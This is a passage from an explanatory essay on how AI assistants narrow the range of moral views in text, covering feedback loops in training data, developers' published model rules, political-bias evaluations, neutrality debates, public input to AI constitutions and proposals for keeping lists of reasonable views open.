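People just inside the first group end up with the texts that misrepresent them most. Their views differ noticeably from the default, but not enough to be worth explaining.

If the next model is trained on these texts, its data covers a narrower range of views than people really hold. It then pulls each text harder toward the average, so the same explanation has less effect and more people give up explaining. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". They proved that if everyone uses the assistant and all views lie within some fixed distance of the average, all texts become identical after a finite number of rounds, however little effort communicating takes, as long as that effort is constant and above zero. This happens even if the assistant learns perfectly from its data.

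People who write without the assistant can stop texts from growing ever more alike. In the model, as long as some people can still do this without too much difficulty, variety never falls below a certain level, though it may rise and fall in cycles. As texts become alike, people with unusual views stop using the assistant, and their own writing restores variety to the training data. The assistant then suits them better, so they return, and the cycle begins again. The recovery depends on people like the vegan who writes her own essay for view D. If they lost the skill or habit of writing alone, it would be weaker.

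Castro and colleagues also simulated adding human writing to each round of training. Writing from the most unusual 1 percent of people kept the variance at 0.57, compared with 1 in the population. Writing from the 50 percent closest to the average kept it at only 0.05, because it mostly duplicated what the assistant already produced. A developer who commissions new moral essays would therefore do better to seek unusual views than more typical ones.

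An answer that lists several views would change which views are easy to express. Someone who holds C could choose it in a few words instead of accepting an essay for A. Someone with an unlisted view, or an unusual reason for C, would still have to explain it at length. The result might be four clusters of similar essays instead of one. Something like this happened in the simulations by Castro and colleagues, where texts gathered around a few positions away from the average, which then attracted other texts.

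An assistant could instead ask users for their own view before it writes anything. In the model, this helps only if answering takes little effort, especially for people with unusual views, because users who find it too much work will accept the default. Castro and colleagues proved that variety can recover completely if communicating with the assistant gets easier fast enough. If it gets easier too slowly, the texts can become identical first, and later improvements then have no effect because the assistant's output no longer depends on what users tell it.

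The model by Castro and colleagues holds people's views fixed, so it leaves out another possible benefit of asking people for their views first. A view that someone writes down before reading the assistant's answer is independent of that answer, although earlier conversations may have influenced it. The assistant should probably not receive this written view right away, because Mundada and colleagues found that models cover fewer views when the prompt includes the user's belief. A program could save what the user wrote, show the range of views, and pass the user's text to the assistant only when the user asks for help with an essay.

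## Who decides which views are reasonable, and how the list can change

An assistant usually answers without anything like the list of four views on eating meat. Its developer writes general rules for handling disagreement, and the model applies them to each question. In practice, those rules and the model's interpretation of them determine which views count as reasonable.

### What developers tell their models

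OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, when the company reorganized it around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It still makes objectivity the default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from a guess about what they want to hear.

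Versions of the Spec from 2025 say that to be objective on a moral question, the model should describe the significant views fairly and in their strongest form, and give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. The model should generally not take a stance, except to say plainly that violations of basic human rights are wrong. This is close to a range answer with weights, but the model has to judge which views are significant.

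Some moral questions don't get a range of views. In one example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, and the approved reply begins by saying that only the user can decide. In another, from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it dwells on whether the business is ethical. Users who don't raise the moral question themselves may therefore never see a moral view on it.

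OpenAI justifies this restraint by saying that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet the company concedes that deciding what counts as helpful and safe involves value judgments, which more intelligent models would not remove. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text.

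Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. On contested questions, the two companies ask for similar behavior. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Claude may decline to give its view even when asked. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so and avoid false balance. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to argue for positions it doesn't hold in terms their supporters would recognize, which is roughly what Mill thought only a believer could do.

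Anthropic tests part of this. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political viewpoints, and a Claude model graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides equally well in 95 percent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. But Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46 percent of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent. A model can therefore be fair to two users who disagree while telling each little about the other's position. The test also includes only two sides per topic, and views B and C on meat don't clearly belong to either.

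Meta stated a similar aim when it released Llama 4 in 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote its goal that the model should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favoring some views over others. Of the three companies' statements, Meta's comes closest to fixing the number of views in advance, since "both sides" implies two.

Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026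 Spec.

A critic can at least compare the rules with the answers, but it is harder to tell from the rules where a borderline view falls. thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. An example about slavery would not help a model decide whether to include view D.

### What the US government requires

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

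The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The government therefore demands neutrality and decides, in the same document, that one contested set of ideas is not neutral. Supporters can reply that a buyer may specify what it wants, and that the order still allows users to ask for those ideas.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. The requirement works through contracts, under which vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report problems. These rules don't govern what an assistant tells the public about eating meat, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to train it to satisfy the stricter customer.

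### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model can't be neutral, though developers and the government both present neutrality as achievable. Their reasons are that people disagree about what neutrality is, and that training data, algorithms and interactions with users all introduce bias. They add that neutrality isn't always desirable.

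However an assistant handles the meat question, it affects the balance between the views. Giving all four views equal space favors D relative to its support, while giving each view space in proportion to its support favors A. Declining to answer leaves people with whatever they already believed, which favors the majority view.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite Fisher and colleagues' paper as having shown that neutrality is impossible, which slightly overstates its result. It is a position paper, and its conclusion depends on how demanding the definition of neutrality is. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single output, such as refusing or presenting several reasonable views. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating all requests by the same standard or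 disclosing the system's biases. The last is to have many systems with different leanings.

If neutrality comes in degrees, a developer can't defend a boundary between reasonable and unreasonable views just by calling it neutral. The developer has to say which approximation of neutrality it chose, and people can then object to that choice.

### Asking the public

Members of the public can also decide which views are reasonable. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. Some of their comments led to changes, but OpenAI's staff still approved the text, and the company said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

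*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a more complete attempt. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an assistant should follow. Participants could vote on other people's statements and add their own in Polis, the opinion-mapping tool that OvertonBench later adapted. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The votes revealed two opinion groups, though most statements had wide support in both.

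The researchers turned statements with broad support across the groups into a constitution and trained a small Claude model on it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public version emphasized objectivity and impartiality more, and more often described good behavior instead of prohibiting bad behavior. The model trained on it showed less social bias on nine dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's version. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, math and helpfulness, and reflected political views to a similar degree.

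Polis measures agreement across groups by estimating the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplying the shares. Suppose there are two groups, one three times as large as the other. If 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 81 percent support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. A statement with 70 percent support in each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher. Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one, because a statement needs support in both groups to score well.

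This makes sense for writing rules that everyone has to live under, but it would be a bad way to list reasonable moral views because it would remove the ones that divide people. OvertonBench instead uses similar votes to keep each group's distinct view. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a collective constitution preserves the full distribution of disagreement.

Both projects also depended on Americans who signed up for an online study. Asking the public moves the decision about individual views out of the company, but researchers still have to choose the questions and the method of grouping, as they did in both projects.

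### Five ways to keep a list open

Any list of reasonable views will leave some out, so its openness depends on whether people can notice an omission and correct it. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, and Wu and Bodhwani describe most of them.

One option is to keep a separate reference set for each group. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect several candidate views, and record which ones each group finds relevant or defensible. An assistant could then report, for example, that Hindus and Catholics both regard view C as reasonable but only one of the groups takes view D seriously. A model would get no credit for attributing a stereotyped position to a group unless the group's members supported it.

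Separate sets would reveal errors that a national average hides. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the population average of 50 percent, though it is wrong about both groups.

Dividing a population into smaller groups leaves fewer survey respondents in each. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. If a tenth of that group held some view, there would be about a 12 percent chance that none of those 20 respondents held it. Someone also has to decide which groups count, and people who disagree with their own group may still be treated as holding its views.

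Another safeguard is to state the source of each view. Wu and Bodhwani want datasets to record who proposed and who validated each view, including any disagreement about whether it was reasonable. A range answer could then include the survey that view D came from, the survey's date, the number of people who supported the view, and a quote from one of them. Readers would see who drew up the list and could judge whether those people were well placed to do so. The perspectives that Fu and colleagues used in training would be recorded as written by a chatbot and approved by reviewers.

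Sources document only the views that someone collected. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, respondents can't select a view that never reaches the list of candidates, so even a diverse group of raters may not expose the gap. They recommend seeking out views that are absent from common model outputs. That could mean interviewing people, reading older books or consulting small religious communities, all of which are slower and more expensive than asking a model for more ideas.

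A list can also carry a date and expire unless researchers survey people again. OpenAI already treats its rules this way. *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 18 revision that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The reorganized version followed ten weeks later with a public log of changes. That log records changes in the company's rules, but nobody publishes a comparable record of which moral views its models present.

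Repeated surveys would let new views in and show when old ones had lost support, but they would also introduce random changes. If exactly 5 percent of people hold D and each survey asks 400 of them, the measured share will usually fall between about 3 and 7 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, D would miss the list in nearly half of the surveys even if nobody changed their mind. A developer could remove a view only after it missed the threshold three times in a row, which would cut D's risk of removal over any three surveys to about one in ten.

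A new survey would have the feedback problem too. If assistants have spent a year telling people that A, B and C are the reasonable views, some respondents may repeat that list. The survey would then measure the assistants' influence along with people's independent opinions. Asking respondents how they formed their views, or comparing heavy users of assistants with people who rarely use them, might help separate the two, though heavy users probably differ in other ways.

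Rare views can be scored separately. In the weighted version of coverage, leaving out D lowers an answer's score by only 0.05, so a developer who wants a higher score has little reason to restore it. Reporting how many views held by fewer than, say, 10 percent of people appear in the answers would show when they are left out. Wu and Bodhwani recommend such a check alongside any overall measure. They also advise comparing automated judges' decisions with people's, particularly on views the judges may have learned little about.

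This fixes the incentive, but problems with the evidence remain. Small numbers of respondents make the score uncertain, and a developer could score well by adding a single sentence about each rare view. The score also can't account for views that the survey missed.

The last safeguard is to let users steer the model to views beyond the list. Someone who wants the best case for D can ask for it, and OpenAI's rules allow explicit requests of this kind. Whether the result is faithful needs testing, because a model can respond strongly to an instruction and still get the view wrong. Wu and Bodhwani suggest the following measure for a group g:

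Δ = D(P₀, P_g) − D(P_s, P_g)

P_g is how the group's members answer, P₀ is how the model answers without steering, and P_s is how the model answers when told to speak for the group. D is a distance between distributions, such as half the sum of the absolute differences. A positive Δ means steering moved the model's answers closer to the group's.

A model can get a positive score and still caricature a group. Suppose 10 percent of an animal-welfare group's members hold view A, 20 percent B, 30 percent C and 40 percent D. Without steering, the model answers A 90 percent of the time and B the rest, at a distance of 0.8 from the group. With steering, it answers D every time, at a distance of 0.6. Δ is 0.2, so the model has improved, but it now presents a divided group as unanimous. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani also want tests on questions where groups hardly differ, to catch models that invent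 disagreement.

Steering also helps only people who know what to ask for. A reader who has never heard of D won't request it, so steering works best alongside a range answer that mentions D.

### Many assistants in place of varied answers

All of these safeguards are meant to make one assistant's answers more open. A different approach is to let each assistant have its own moral outlook and rely on there being many assistants. R Street, an American think tank that favors free markets and limited government, argues for this in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*.

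R Street's argument starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that genuine goods such as justice and mercy can conflict and that no calculation will reconcile them all. If he was right, a single moral framework for every assistant would suppress some of those goods. R Street also argues on practical grounds that if all assistants share the same assumptions, one design flaw affects them all, whereas systems with different values can expose each other's mistakes.

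R Street would let general assistants develop different apparent temperaments through feedback from their users. These assistants could express ideas that many reasonable people find offensive, as long as they did nothing illegal. Systems that do high-stakes professional work, such as surgery, would follow their profession's ethical code. R Street also says governments should avoid mandatory moral codes and protect open-source models, so that no company or state decides what morality all assistants follow.

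Ten assistants that each defended a different position would add varied texts to the moral corpus, even if each one always gave a single verdict. No one would need to write a master list of reasonable views or calculate each view's share.

Each view's share of the answers would then depend on how much people use the assistants that defend it. Suppose six of ten assistants defend A, two defend B, one defends C and one defends D. If all ten are used equally, D appears in a tenth of the answers. If the assistant that defends D has 1 percent of the users, D appears in 1 percent of the answers, however many people hold it. Readers who consult a single assistant would also see fewer views than a range answer shows them.

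Specialized assistants can also have fixed lists of reasonable views. R Street praises Magisterium AI, which answers from Catholic teaching, and Rebbe.io, which draws on rabbinic sources. It notes that Magisterium AI leans toward doctrinal conservatism and declines to speculate even on questions that divide the Church. Such an assistant adds a perspective to the wider debate but may narrow debate among Catholics.

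The proposal also assumes that different companies' models will give different answers. R Street points out that leading models differ in architecture, approach to alignment and governance. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences show up in the output. They collected 26,000 requests that real users had made to chatbots, each with many possible good answers. They then had 25 models answer 100 representative ones 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers.

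Each model tended to give similar answers to the same request, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. The most similar pair, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen, came from two separate Chinese companies, and DeepSeek-V3's answers were almost as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

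The researchers could not establish the cause, because companies disclose little about how they train their models. Shared data sources and training on other models' output are both plausible explanations. In either case, adding more companies wouldn't necessarily add more views.

The study doesn't settle the matter for moral questions. Many of its requests were for creative writing, and a measure of similar meaning can rate two essays on eating meat as close because they share a subject, even if they reach opposite conclusions. Tests of moral and political answers had more mixed results. Russo and colleagues' panel of ten models matched people's verdicts barely better than the best single model did, but in OvertonBench, pooling eight models raised coverage from an average of 0.39 to 0.687.

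That rise is small for eight models. If each had an independent 39 percent chance of covering any given view, together they would cover 1 − 0.61⁸, or about 98 percent. Reaching 0.687 would take only between two and three independent models. The shortfall doesn't prove that the companies' models share blind spots, because some views may be hard for any answer to satisfy, which would produce the same pattern. Still, a reader who consulted all eight would gain far less than they would from eight independent models.

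Developers' rules may reduce the differences further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all ask for balance on contested questions, and US agencies want neutral models from every vendor. If all of them succeeded, people would get much the same range of views from whichever assistant they chose. R Street's plan depends on companies letting their assistants take sides, but large companies with customers of every political persuasion have little commercial reason to do that. Smaller developers and religious or civic groups have more reason, so the supply of open models they can adapt is important to the plan.
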